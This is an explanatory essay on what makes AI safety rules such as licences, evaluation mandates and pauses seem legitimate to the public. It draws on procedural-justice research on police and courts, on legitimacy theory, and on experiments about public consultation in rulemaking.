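# What makes the public accept AI safety rules as legitimate

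## What it means to accept a rule as legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an authority has the right to make a rule and that people should obey the rule for that reason. Sociologists have studied it in governments since the early twentieth century. Psychologists and criminologists later applied the idea to police forces and courts, and much of the evidence comes from research on them. Legitimacy matters to rule-makers because people who think an authority is in the right will partly enforce its rules themselves, while an authority that people merely fear has to keep watching them.

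AI safety rules are meant to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping their operators' control. Members of the US Congress spent much of 2026 drafting such rules, and most of the drafts rely on licences, evaluation mandates or pauses.

A *licence* is official permission that a company needs to train or release a model above some threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would in effect create a licence system. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which laboratories may work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary could adjust the threshold as the technology changes, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026).

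An *evaluation mandate* is a legal duty to submit a model to tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour, often by outsiders. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, the government would license independent verifiers to check the largest developers, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A mandate can come close to a licensing requirement. Under a 2025 Senate bill, whose text Congress.wiki reproduces, nobody could deploy an advanced system without complying with a federal evaluation programme, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

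A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or releasing advanced AI, which legislators can order or a company can adopt. Sanders and Casar's bill, officially summarized in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would stop advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. People who evade the halt would face up to 20 years in prison.

All of these give somebody the power to stop a company from doing what it wants. People can object to the power itself or to how its holder uses it, and polls and debates about AI often don't distinguish between the two objections.

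### One refusal, five reactions

Suppose Congress has set up an AI agency, and the agency refuses a company a licence to release its newest model because testers found that the model could plan an attack on a power grid. No such agency exists, but legislators have considered a similar power. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relayed reporting by Reuters.

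Three people hear the news. A teacher who worries about AI is delighted. The owner of a small software firm, who had planned a product around the model, thinks the refusal is absurd. The chief executive of the refused company also thinks it is absurd, and has lost far more money.

The teacher's delight shows *support*, because she wanted this outcome. A pollster who asks whether the government should regulate AI also measures support, and learns little about how people regard the regulator. The teacher might have been just as pleased if an accident had stopped the company. Her view of the agency will show in how she reacts when it licenses a model she fears.

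The software owner opposed the refusal, but he may still show *decision acceptance*, a willingness to go along with a particular decision, including one the person opposed. He complains, but he drops the product and doesn't join the campaign to abolish the agency. He may do this only because he is busy or expects the campaign to fail. He shows *perceived legitimacy* only if he thinks the decision was the agency's to make, even if he also thinks the agency made it badly.

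Whether people accept a rule as legitimate can depend mainly on who they think should make it. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked that government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". Presumably they would not be satisfied with an identically worded standard written by the companies.

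*Compliance* means doing what a rule requires, whatever the motive. In this case only the company can comply, by keeping the model off the market. Its chief executive may do that because she thinks the agency has the right to refuse, because releasing the model would alarm her customers, or only because she fears penalties. Outsiders can't tell these motives apart, since the model stays unreleased in each case. Her motive matters where inspectors cannot see, because it affects whether the company keeps using the model internally and how candidly it reports its next test results.

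The criminologists Bottoms and Tankebe use an example from the legal philosopher Herbert Hart to distinguish obeying out of fear from accepting authority. A hostage feels *obliged* to do what a gunman says, while a citizen who recognises the state's authority feels an *obligation* to obey it. An executive who thinks only about the fine sees the agency roughly as the hostage sees the gunman.

She may also sue without rejecting the agency's authority. Obeying a decision while challenging it in the court the law provides is an ordinary way to dispute it and still accept the system behind it.

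### Whose acceptance counts

Studies of policing mostly concern people who must obey the rules, such as drivers at a traffic stop. An AI safety rule gives a teacher nothing to obey, but the general public's acceptance still matters because voters can keep an agency open or elect people who will close it.

*AI companies* do have to obey the rules, and they hold most of the information a regulator needs. They also try to shape the rules. In June 2026, OpenAI published its own complete federal framework. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the plan would write several state AI laws into federal law, then override the states. It would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

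*Those who lose out under a rule* overlap with both groups. They include the software owner and also engineers, since Wilkins reports that Sanders and Casar's bill provides for banning individual employees from the industry for ten years. They might also include patients, if a delayed model would have sped up research on their disease. People in this group lose something definite, so they have more reason than the teacher to examine closely how the agency reached its decision.

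The same feature may make a rule more acceptable to one audience and less acceptable to another. Companies may accept a standard more readily if they helped to draft it, but the organisations behind the ARI letter would distrust it for that reason.

### Believing in an authority and deserving belief

The essay *Critical Responsiveness* (2025) opens with two questions: "Why do people put up with others' power over them? And should they?" Social scientists have mostly worked on the first question and philosophers on the second, and both groups use the word "legitimacy" for their answers.

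The social-scientific use of "legitimacy" goes back to the German sociologist Max Weber. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Weber held that a regime is legitimate when the people involved in it have a certain faith in it. That faith may come from the age of the order, reverence for its leaders, or trust in its legality. A new AI agency has no tradition behind it and is unlikely to have a charismatic head, so it would have to rely on legality. Weber thought this faith was worth studying because it produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does. The American psychologist Tom Tyler gave the idea its modern form. He defines legitimacy as a property of an authority that leads people to believe the authority is appropriate, proper and just, so that they defer to it willingly rather than from fear or hope of reward. His studies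 of police and courts link this belief to obeying the law.

An authority has *moral legitimacy*, by contrast, if it really has the right that people credit it with. Philosophers disagree about the standard. Some ask what could justify the state in coercing anyone. Joseph Raz, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, asks whether people would do better at acting on the reasons they already have if they followed the authority than if they relied on their own judgement. In the licence example, the company already has good reason not to release a model that could black out a city. If the agency has seen test results from every developer, and has no launch date to meet, it may well judge the danger better than the company can. In that case the agency passes Raz's test, even if the chief executive doesn't think it has the right to refuse. A popular refusal would still fail the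 test if the agency's staff could not understand a test report.

People can believe in an authority that lacks the right to make a rule, or doubt one that has it. If the agency had refused the licence as a favour to a rival firm and hidden this well, the teacher, the owner and even the chief executive might all still believe in authority it had not earned. Abiri (2026) is concerned with the opposite case, and argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a full legitimacy crisis, because good performance does not establish anyone's right to set the system's goals. A careful and correct regulator could face the same problem.

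Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief that power is rightful and credits the definition to the political theorist David Beetham. But Beetham attacked that definition in *The Legitimation of Power* (1991) and called Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster". He argued that if legitimacy were only belief, the powerful could manufacture it with good publicity, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe would have fallen in 1989 because their public relations were poor. He held that power is legitimate when people's beliefs *justify* it, which is different from people believing it is legitimate. His example was the British electoral system. British society believed that elections should represent voters, but results had drifted away from the votes cast, so the system's legitimacy had weakened before the public noticed.

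Belief is also only one part of Beetham's account. To be legitimate, power has to follow established rules, the rules have to be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled have to express consent through a recognised action such as voting or making an agreement. In the licence case, an investigator would check whether the statute allowed the refusal, and then whether the company and the public share a principle that supports it, perhaps that the maker of a dangerous product should show it to be safe. Consent is harder to establish. Beetham held that acts of consent bind people even when they act from self-interest, but it is hard to count a licence application as consent when the company has no other legal way to sell its model.

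Beetham thought that asking people whether power is legitimate means looking in the wrong place, since the evidence is public. That goes too far if the aim is to predict who will go along with a rule, because what the software owner does next depends on his beliefs, including the false ones. Someone also has to find out which principles people share. On AI there may not be many yet, and Beetham counted a lack of shared belief as itself a weakness in legitimacy. His objection has force against anyone who treats a high approval score as proof that a regulator deserves its power.

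### How researchers measure the belief

The best-developed survey questions are about the police. Researchers in Tyler's tradition read people a set of statements, record how strongly they agree, and combine the answers into a score. Some statements are about a duty to obey, such as "You should obey the police even when you think the police are wrong." Others are about trust ("The police can be trusted to make decisions that are right for your community") or shared values ("The police stand up for values that are important to you").

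The score depends heavily on which statements it includes. The software owner might rate the same three statements about the AI agency, on a scale from 1 to 5, as 4 for duty, 2 for trust and 1 for values. His duty rating alone would suggest that he accepts the agency as legitimate, but his average across all three is 2.3, below the midpoint, and a headline could report that he rejects it.

Survey items labelled as measures of legitimacy do not always fit the definition. A report for the Government of Canada (2018) recommended two such items. "I feel a moral duty to follow police orders" fits the definition well, but "I generally support how the police usually act" is closer to support. The report did separate both items from willingness to help the police and from ratings of how good a job the police are doing.

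The duty questions can also mislead, as the criminologist Justice Tankebe has argued for years. Fear may lead people to say they should obey, and so may what he calls "dull compulsion", a resigned sense that there is no alternative (Oxford Faculty of Law, 2015, reporting on a talk). The chief executive who dreads the fine could agree that she should obey the agency even when it is wrong, and a researcher would then mistake her fear for a belief that the agency is legitimate.

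Researchers in Scotland tried to separate moral duty from fear by giving drivers whom the police had stopped more precise statements about each, such as "I only obey the police because I am afraid of them." Answers to the two sets of statements were only weakly related, so fear was not simply the reverse of felt duty. Fewer than one driver in ten returned the questionnaire, so the study was worth repeating. *Measuring normative obligation to obey the police* tested the moral-duty statements on 1,509 people in the United States. *Distinguishing between normative and non-normative motivations to obey the police* (2023), which added new items in a survey of 1,494 people, notes that the Scottish scales appear to avoid the older questions' problems.

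Researchers disagree about whether fair treatment causes legitimacy or is part of it. Tankebe (2013), in *Viewing Things Differently*, proposed that police legitimacy consists of fair procedure, fair distribution, lawfulness and effectiveness, and treated the feeling of obligation separately. Tyler and others treat fair procedure as a cause of legitimacy. If a study counts fairness as part of its legitimacy score, treating people more fairly raises the score automatically, so the study can't show whether fairness changes anyone's view of the authority's right to decide.

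Statistics alone will not settle whether fairness is part of legitimacy or a cause of it. A study of policing in southern China concluded that fairness, lawfulness and effectiveness are components of legitimacy. Jackson and Bradford (2019) replied in *Blurring the distinction between empirical and normative legitimacy* that the same fitted statistical model is consistent with both views. Using surveys from 30 countries, they showed that a researcher would probably find spurious support for the component view almost anywhere. The choice between the two views therefore has to rest on argument. Defining perceived legitimacy as a belief about the right to decide keeps fairness out of the measure, so researchers can test whether fairness affects legitimacy.

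### Two kinds of survey experiment

A correlation between fairness and legitimacy could also arise because people who already like an authority describe everything it does as fair. Researchers can help rule this out with a *vignette experiment*, in which people judge different versions of a short scenario. Half might read that the AI agency heard the company's case before refusing the licence, and half that it did not. Because researchers assign the versions at random, a clear gap between the two groups' answers must come from the altered sentence.

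The altered sentence may also change beliefs that the researcher didn't intend to change. A reader who learns of a hearing may infer that the agency got its facts right, so the gap in responses would partly reflect confidence in the outcome. *Evaluating the causal mechanisms to police legitimacy and compliance* raises this problem with police vignettes, where researchers must check that the effect occurs through the mechanism their theory names.

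In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their choices. Respondents might compare two AI licensing schemes that differ in who runs them, how large the fines are and whether a refused company can appeal. If they choose 58 per cent of the schemes with an appeal and 42 per cent of those without, allowing an appeal raises a scheme's chance of being chosen by 16 percentage points, averaged over the other features. This is a good way to learn which rules people prefer, but it measures support rather than whether people accept a rule as legitimate. A respondent can prefer the scheme with an appeal and still think that the government has no right to license AI at all.

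## Does fair treatment lead people to obey? Evidence from police and courts

The most influential theory of how authorities win acceptance, Tom Tyler's, describes a causal chain. When an official follows a fair procedure, the person affected judges it to be fair, which strengthens her belief that the authority has the right to decide. That belief leads her to comply, even later when nobody is watching. If the theory applies to AI rules, an agency that refuses a licence should listen to the company and explain its reasons. The chief executive would then feel fairly treated, believe the agency had the right to refuse, and report her next test results candidly.

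Fair treatment can fail to produce obedience at any of three steps. A developer may think a scrupulous hearing was just for show. She may think the hearing was fair but still believe that government has no business licensing software. Or she may accept the agency's authority and break the rule anyway, because a rival is about to release a similar model. Researchers have tested these steps mostly on drivers, offenders and people living on high-crime streets.

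### Where the theory came from

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the founding experiments, collected in *Procedural Justice* (1975). In one, students playing a business game were accused of cheating and went through a mock trial. In some trials each side had its own advocate, while in others a single investigator working for the judge presented the evidence for both. Students rated the trials with advocates as fairer, whether they won or lost. Thibaut and Walker concluded that people will leave the decision to a judge so long as they keep some control over what the judge hears.

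Most decisions by authorities don't involve a trial, and in 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed a broader test of fairness with six requirements. A fair procedure treats people and cases consistently, keeps out the decision-maker's self-interest and prejudice, uses accurate information, provides a way to correct mistakes, takes account of everyone affected, and meets ordinary ethical standards such as not deceiving people. The Senate draft's right to challenge a refusal in federal court would satisfy the requirement about correcting mistakes.

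Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) examined whether fair procedures make people obey the law, which neither Leventhal nor Thibaut and Walker had shown. Interviewers questioned 1,575 Chicago residents by telephone in 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. They asked how often people broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, how likely they thought the police were to catch them, and whether they felt they ought to obey. Residents who thought the authorities were legitimate reported breaking fewer laws, even after Tyler accounted for their fear of punishment. Their moral view of an offence predicted their behaviour better than their view of the authorities did.

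In the second round of interviews, Tyler looked at people who had dealt with the police or a court during the year. Those who felt fairly treated had a better opinion of the authorities than would be expected from their earlier answers, and fair treatment mattered more than whether they got what they wanted. This improved on a single survey because Tyler knew what people had thought beforehand. But he did not control how the police treated anyone, and he relied on residents to report their own law-breaking.

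Tyler later turned these findings into a general model. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of procedural justice* describes it as a psychological path from perceived fairness to long-term acceptance of authorities and cooperation with them. The model therefore predicts that how fairly people feel they were treated in an encounter will still affect what they do months later.

### Control or respect

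Thibaut and Walker explained their results by arguing that people want control over the evidence because it helps them get a good outcome, or at least a deserved one. On this view, a hearing is worth having only if it might change the decision. A company would value a hearing where it could show that an AI agency's testers had made an error, but would value it much less if the agency had already made up its mind.

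Tyler and the psychologist Allan Lind offered a rival explanation in the late 1980s. They argued that people read their treatment as a sign of their standing in a group. An officer who listens to a driver and speaks politely shows that he regards her as a full member of the community. If that is why fairness matters, courtesy should have an effect even when the outcome is already fixed. The most direct tests are experiments in which people speak only after a decision is final.

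The group explanation also implies that some people will care less than others about fair treatment. MacQueen and Bradford (2015), in *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*, summarise the theory as saying that people are especially alert to fairness when the authority represents a group they feel they belong to. Executives at a French or Chinese developer may care little whether a US agency sees them as valued members of a group. They would still want a chance to correct its mistakes, so an agency that regulates foreign companies might gain more from a good appeals process than from considerate officials. MacQueen and Bradford mention another possible exception, which is that people in some developing countries may care more about whether the police are effective than whether they are fair.

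### What surveys show

*Procedural justice perceptions, legitimacy beliefs, and compliance with the law* (Walters and Bolger, 2018) combined 64 studies covering about 112,000 people. It measured the correlations between how fair people thought the authorities were, how legitimate they thought the authorities were, and how much they complied with the law. A correlation can range from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for.

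| Relationship | All studies | Studies that followed people over time |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived fairness and legitimacy | .47 | .37 |
| Legitimacy and compliance | .14 | .23 |
| Perceived fairness and compliance | .10 | .06 |

The correlation of .47 means that ratings of fairness account for about 22 per cent of the variation in how legitimate people think an authority is, which is a lot for a survey of attitudes. But the correlation is partly an effect of measurement, because most of the studies counted general trust in the police or courts as part of legitimacy, and people who trust the police tend to call them fair.

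Perceived fairness accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation in compliance, and legitimacy for about 2 per cent. These figures may be low partly because people forget or hide their offences. Many of the studies also asked about present beliefs and past offending, so the supposed effect came before its supposed cause.

Walters and Bolger then estimated the whole chain from fairness through legitimacy to compliance. Across all the samples, people who rated the authorities' fairness one standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers are spread) above average scored 0.455 standard deviations higher on legitimacy. A one-standard-deviation rise in legitimacy went with a rise of 0.115 standard deviations in compliance. Multiplying the two gives an association between fairness and compliance, through legitimacy, of 0.052 standard deviations. The direct association between fairness and compliance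 was about the same size.

In the studies that followed people over time, fair treatment was no longer directly associated with compliance, but it was still associated with legitimacy, and legitimacy with later compliance. This fits Tyler's view that fairness works through legitimacy. But there were only 12 such samples, and the correlation between legitimacy and later compliance fell from .225 to .19 when Walters and Bolger corrected for the likelihood that journals had not published weak results. These studies are still the best evidence that seeing an authority as legitimate is related to obeying it.

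There is less research on courts, and the results vary. Walters and Bolger's collection includes a study by Baker and colleagues (2015) of 814 women whom US courts had sent to jail or prison. The women's ratings of how fairly the courts behaved correlated at only .14 with their belief in the legal system's legitimacy. In a study of 311 male inmates that Baker published two years later, the correlation was .32. Both times, the researchers asked about fairness and legitimacy together, so they couldn't tell which belief came first.

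Canada and Hiday (2014) followed 80 defendants over time in a US mental health court, which supervises treatment as an alternative to ordinary punishment. Walters and Bolger record a correlation of −.19 between how fair these people thought the process was and how well they complied. This result doesn't support the idea that defendants who feel fairly treated go on to follow the court's orders. It also doesn't show that fairness reduced compliance, because a correlation of that size in a group of 80 could easily be due to chance.

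### What happened when police changed their behaviour

A survey can't show what would have happened if the same driver had met a politer officer, so researchers need to vary the treatment themselves. In the first large field trial, Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues worked with traffic police at 60 roadside breath-test checkpoints in Queensland, Australia (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012).

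At 30 randomly chosen checkpoints, officers followed their usual routine of introducing themselves, giving a brief explanation and carrying out a test that took less than 20 seconds. CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)* describes the longer script they followed at the other 30. They told drivers that the stop was random, to show neutrality. They said they were worried about people dying in crashes, asked drivers for their views on preventing crime, and ended by thanking them. Drivers then received a questionnaire to fill in at home.

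Drivers who had heard the script thought the police had been fairer and were more satisfied. They were also slightly more likely to say that they had done what the officer told them. The differences were small. If we picked one driver at random from each group, the one who had heard the script would be more satisfied about 55 per cent of the time and more compliant about 52 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. "Compliance" here meant cooperating at a checkpoint that drivers could not avoid, so it does not measure whether they drove drunk afterwards.

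The trial's most quoted result is harder to interpret. Of the drivers who had heard the script, 17.4 per cent said the stop had changed how they thought about the police, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who hadn't. But as CrimeSolutions points out, the question didn't ask whether their views had changed for better or worse. Only 13 per cent of drivers returned the questionnaire, and irritated drivers may have thrown it away. However, MacQueen and Bradford cite a later analysis in which the results held up against moderate bias of this kind.

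Drivers in Queensland could not change their breath-test readings by talking to the officer. If they were still more satisfied when officers asked for their views, control over the outcome cannot be the whole reason fairness matters. The group explanation fits the results better, but so does the simpler idea that people like good manners.

MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the trial in Scotland over the winter of 2013–14, but the results went in the opposite direction. They randomly assigned Scotland's 20 road policing units either to carry on as before or to add a set of key messages and a leaflet to each stop. Drivers' ratings of fairness and satisfaction improved slightly in the areas where officers carried on as before, but not where they used the new messages. The difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level, and legitimacy did not change measurably. Only 816 of more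 than 12,000 drivers replied.

The results may differ partly because Scottish officers had less room to improve. The law there doesn't allow random breath tests, so officers already talked to drivers while they checked lights and tyres, and many routinely explained themselves and put people at ease. At least 80 per cent of drivers gave a favourable answer to each question about the encounter. In Queensland, by contrast, the script replaced stops in which officers said almost nothing.

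That could explain why the messages didn't help, but not why they might have done harm. To find out, MacQueen and Bradford held nine group interviews with officers who had taken part, reported in *Where did it all go wrong?* (2016). The government had just merged Scotland's eight police forces into one, and many officers felt that their organisation was treating them unfairly. The researchers suspect that this resentment affected how officers dealt with drivers. Instructions had also come down through the ranks, and some officers misunderstood the trial's purpose or ignored parts of it. An AI agency could have similar trouble if its managers impose a consultation procedure that the technical staff consider a waste of time.

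Other researchers have tried training officers instead of giving them a script. In Chicago, Wood, Tyler and Papachristos (2020) studied a one-day course that 8,480 officers took at different times, which let them compare officers who had taken it with those still waiting. They reported that the course cut complaints by 10 per cent and use of force by 6.4 per cent over two years. Wood, Tyler and colleagues' *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* later explained that a subtle statistical problem had inflated these estimates. With a better method, they found suggestive evidence of less force and no statistically significant fall in complaints. Even the original figures were about what officers did, so they could not show whether residents came to see the police as more legitimate.

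There is stronger evidence that training can change officers' conduct. In *Shaping Police Officer Mindsets and Behaviors*, Canales, Santini and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 1,854 officers in Mexico City and trained 966 of them. They sent people posing as ordinary citizens to see how officers behaved in the field. Trained officers viewed fair procedure more favourably and also acted on it. The training worked better when officers' managers had taken it too, and changed behaviour less among officers who patrolled dangerous areas. The trial did not measure the public's belief in police authority.

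Canales and colleagues also write that perceived fairness determines compliance with the law more than any other factor. That is hard to reconcile with the correlation of .10 in Walters and Bolger's review. AIR's *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (2025), which covers reforms meant to reduce police violence, reports that there is still "scant data" to support adopting specific policies or courses.

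The trial that comes closest to testing the whole chain is by Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*. They picked 120 crime hot spots, which were residential street segments with a lot of crime, in Tucson, Cambridge (Massachusetts) and Houston. Half of the streets, chosen at random, got officers who had taken a five-day course in fair treatment, and half got officers who had only had brief training in hot-spot tactics. Tyler himself was among those who advised on the course. Over nine months in each city, the researchers measured almost every step:

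- **What officers did.** Observers who didn't know which officers had taken the course rode along and recorded 508 interactions. Trained officers gave people more of a hearing, were more neutral and respectful, and made over 60 per cent fewer arrests.
- **What residents thought of the police.** Household surveys before and after found that residents of the streets with trained officers were less likely to think that police harassed people or used too much force. Their ratings of police fairness and legitimacy barely differed from those on the other streets.
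- **How much crime there was.** Recorded incidents were 14 per cent lower, relative to the comparison streets. Calls from the public about crime also fell, but by an amount that could be chance.

Officers behaved more fairly and recorded crime fell, but belief in police legitimacy, which is supposed to connect the two, did not change. Weisburd and colleagues say their findings do not support the process model. They found no improvement in legitimacy, even using a statistical test that makes improvements easier to find.

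The trial doesn't refute the theory, because the residents surveyed weren't necessarily the people officers had stopped, and residents who had no contact with the officers were unlikely to change their view of the police. Trained officers also supplied only about half of the police time on their streets, while untrained colleagues answered emergency calls. The researchers calculated that they could detect effects of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so they could have missed a smaller one.

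It is also unclear why crime fell. An arrest usually produces a crime report, so making fewer arrests could lower recorded crime without preventing any. Weisburd and colleagues doubt this explanation because the fall was larger than average in Cambridge, where officers made few arrests of either kind. Perhaps residents who saw less harassment had fewer confrontations with the police. If so, fair treatment had benefits that did not depend on anyone changing their mind about the authority's right to rule.

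### The dispute about cause

The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep had argued in 2017, about five years before Telep and others published the hot-spots results, that researchers were mistaking correlation for cause. They agreed that people who feel fairly treated also tend to see the police as legitimate, and that people who see the police as legitimate report obeying the law more. But they doubted that getting officers to behave more fairly would make residents more law-abiding. Their 2020 paper, *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, reviewed the newer studies and reached a similar conclusion.

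The correlations could have other causes. Someone raised to respect authority may, for that reason alone, describe a brusque officer as fair, believe in the police and stay within the speed limit. Causation may also run in the opposite direction. People who break the law may provoke rougher treatment from the police. Similarly, an executive who thinks government should regulate AI would probably find the same agency hearing fairer than a libertarian would.

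Some evidence suggests that beliefs shape perceptions in this way. In a study that Walters and Bolger describe, Walters followed 1,142 young men with long records of delinquency. Those who saw the authorities as more legitimate at 18 rated them as fairer at 19, but those who rated them as fairer at 18 did not later see them as more legitimate. Another study of young offenders, *Reassessing the Relationship Between Procedural Justice and Police Legitimacy*, examined which belief came first and how stable differences between people could bias the results. It also leaves in doubt whether fair policing builds legitimacy, although it finds that fairness improves cooperation and compliance. Young offenders have unusual histories with the police, so neither study settles whether the same is true of other groups, such as company lawyers.

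Tyler replied to the 2017 essay in the same journal. According to *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2017), he argued that experiments and other causal studies from several fields were enough to justify going ahead with reform. This is reasonable, since it would be odd if fair treatment raised acceptance in workplaces and laboratories but had no effect on the street. But a student reading about an imaginary officer has nothing at stake, and may be more easily impressed than a driver stopped by a real one. University of Chicago Urban Labs reviewed the research on police training and noted the growing number of laboratory results, but thought it unclear how far they extended to real encounters.

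Some causal evidence counts against the sceptics. Posch, in a thesis that includes a reanalysis of the Scottish trial and several randomised online experiments, concludes that procedural justice has a central causal role. The thesis uses statistical methods that estimate how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. These methods assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the feeling of fairness and the belief in legitimacy, which randomising the treatment doesn't guarantee. For example, an upbringing that encouraged respect for authority would affect both. Nagin and Telep's objection is therefore weaker for the experiments, but it still applies.

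To some extent the two sides were answering different questions. Tyler was asking whether police departments should adopt fairer procedures, which doesn't depend only on compliance, because people are entitled to decent treatment whether or not it makes them obey. Nagin and Telep were asking whether such procedures make people obey the law. Like them, *The limits of procedural justice* finds convincing evidence of an association but little evidence that deliberate reforms bring much more cooperation. It adds the moral objection that even tactics that win compliance need ethical and legal scrutiny. Beetham's worry about legitimacy as good publicity applies here, because an AI company that learned which phrases make a consultation feel fair could use them in a consultation that changed nothing.

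### Which links hold

Officials can learn to treat people more fairly. The randomised trials in Mexico City and at the US hot spots both support this, and in each trial someone other than the officers checked their behaviour. Teaching officials to do this is only a precondition for increasing obedience through fair treatment, and the Scottish trial shows that an organisation can fail even at that.

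People often notice when the police treat them fairly. A review by Mazerolle and colleagues, reported in *Procedural justice and forensic mental health*, combined 14 evaluations of police programmes and found that the odds of people reporting fair treatment were 1.47 times as high where police had used at least one principle of procedural justice. If half of people would ordinarily say the police had been fair, that would raise the figure to about 60 per cent. Across eight evaluations, the odds of compliance or cooperation were 1.62 times as high. These results are encouraging, but the review grouped cooperating with officers together with obeying the law, and it is much easier to get someone to cooperate during a conversation than to change what she does afterwards.

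The step from feeling fairly treated to believing in an authority's right to decide has the strongest correlation, but it is also the step where causation is least certain. Mazerolle and colleagues' combined estimate for legitimacy was positive, at 1.58, but it came from only seven evaluations and was not statistically significant. We can't tell from these evaluations whether the programmes produced a useful gain or none. Walters and Bolger go too far in concluding that the programmes "did nothing" for legitimacy, since the estimate is slightly larger than the one for perceived fairness. The later hot-spots trial makes a large gain less likely, at least among residents who may never have met the officers.

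The evidence on whether belief in an authority leads people to obey it comes from studies that followed people over time. They find a modest but fairly consistent association. No trial described here randomly assigned people to believe in an authority, and it is difficult to see how one could.

An AI agency could therefore expect fair hearings to improve its dealings with the companies that attend, and perhaps to make them more cooperative while its officials are present. It has much weaker grounds for expecting hearings to convince a hostile executive that it has the right to refuse a licence, or to keep her following the rules a year later, so it would be rash to cut back on inspections because the hearings had gone well. The police trials offer even less guidance about the teacher, who will never attend a hearing and will judge the agency by its general policies and by what she reads in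 the news.

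## How being heard affects acceptance

In 1990 the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value being heard for the control it gives them or for the respect it shows them. They asked 179 students to draw up class timetables and meet a target. Some students gave their opinion of the target before the experimenter set it. Others were told the target first, learned that it was final and then gave their opinion. The rest had no chance to give an opinion.

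Students who spoke before the target was set rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke too late to change it, and then those who had no say. So both explanations were partly right. Early speakers probably gave higher ratings than late ones because they had a chance to influence the target. Late speakers had no such chance, so they must have valued being listened to for some other reason.

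*Voice*, in the strict sense, is the chance to state one's view to the decision-maker before the decision. The experiment suggests that an AI agency should ideally hear a company's chief executive before refusing the company a licence, but that meeting her afterwards is better than not meeting her at all. Less comfortably, it also suggests that an authority can earn some credit for a hearing that changes nothing. These findings may not apply to a company that has lost a product, since the students in the experiment had very little at stake.

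The students also spoke for themselves. When a government consults the public about AI, most people, like the teacher, will take no part. The chance to speak will affect their view of the agency only if they care about having it even when they don't use it.

### Inviting the public to comment

US agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they finalise it, a procedure called *notice and comment*. A new AI agency would normally have to do the same with its testing standards. In April 2025, however, the White House told agencies to skip the procedure when repealing unlawful regulations. The law professor Nicholas Bagley has criticised what he calls a "procedure fetish", and doubts that procedures like this one do much to improve the public's view of government.

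Feinstein and Walters, in *Valuing Administrative Democracy*, tested whether ordinary people care. They ran a vignette experiment with 4,050 Americans, who read that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was considering raising the retirement age for airline pilots from 65 to 75. Each person then read one of nine accounts of how the agency would go about it. In the barest account, the FAA wrote the policy and published it. In the others, it involved outsiders in one or two of these ways:

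- **Open invitation.** Anyone interested could comment on the proposal.
- **Balanced outreach.** The FAA also contacted groups that might not respond to an invitation, and waited until it had comments from a varied set of people.
- **Public advocate.** An FAA official whose job was to represent the general public submitted a comment.
- **Stakeholder deliberation.** Airline executives, union leaders, safety advocates and passengers met first to look for a proposal they could agree on.
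- **Mini-public.** A group of ordinary people studied the evidence and voted on the options.

People then answered eight questions about the agency, including how accountable, fair and trustworthy it was, each on a seven-point scale. The table gives the average of the eight answers.

| What the FAA did | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Decided alone | 4.42 |
| Open invitation | 4.57 |
| Public advocate | 4.75 |
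| Mini-public | 4.76 |
| Public advocate and open invitation | 4.78 |
| Mini-public and open invitation | 4.82 |
| Balanced outreach | 4.88 |
| Stakeholder deliberation | 4.88 |
| Stakeholder deliberation and open invitation | 5.05 |

The gap between the top and bottom of the table is about half a standard deviation. If we picked one person at random from each of those two groups, the one who read about stakeholder deliberation and comments would give the higher rating about 64 per cent of the time. For the open invitation alone, the figure is only 53 per cent, and the difference could be due to chance. People who voted for Donald Trump in 2024 gave similar answers to those who voted for Kamala Harris.

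Averaging the eight questions can hide differences between them. On the one that asked how legitimate the FAA's decision-making process was, balanced outreach and stakeholder deliberation each made a clear difference, but neither the open invitation nor the mini-public did by itself. Because this question was about the process, the answers don't show whether people thought the FAA had the right to set a retirement age.

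People also said how they would regard an airline that disagreed with the FAA's eventual rule and refused to follow it, which is a closer measure of perceived legitimacy. All eight forms of participation, including the open invitation, made people think worse of the airline. Customers can also disapprove of an AI company that releases a model without a licence. If enough of them do, the company has a reason to comply that doesn't depend on inspectors.

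Balanced outreach did much better than the open invitation, perhaps because people suspect that an open invitation mostly reaches those who already follow the agency. They may also have taken the extra effort as a sign that the FAA wanted to know what others thought, or noticed that in this version the comments were certain to arrive. Feinstein and Walters changed all of these things at once, so we can't tell which one mattered. Developers and advocacy groups will comment on an AI rule without prompting, so an agency that wanted the benefit of balanced outreach would have to seek out teachers, patients and the owners of small software firms.

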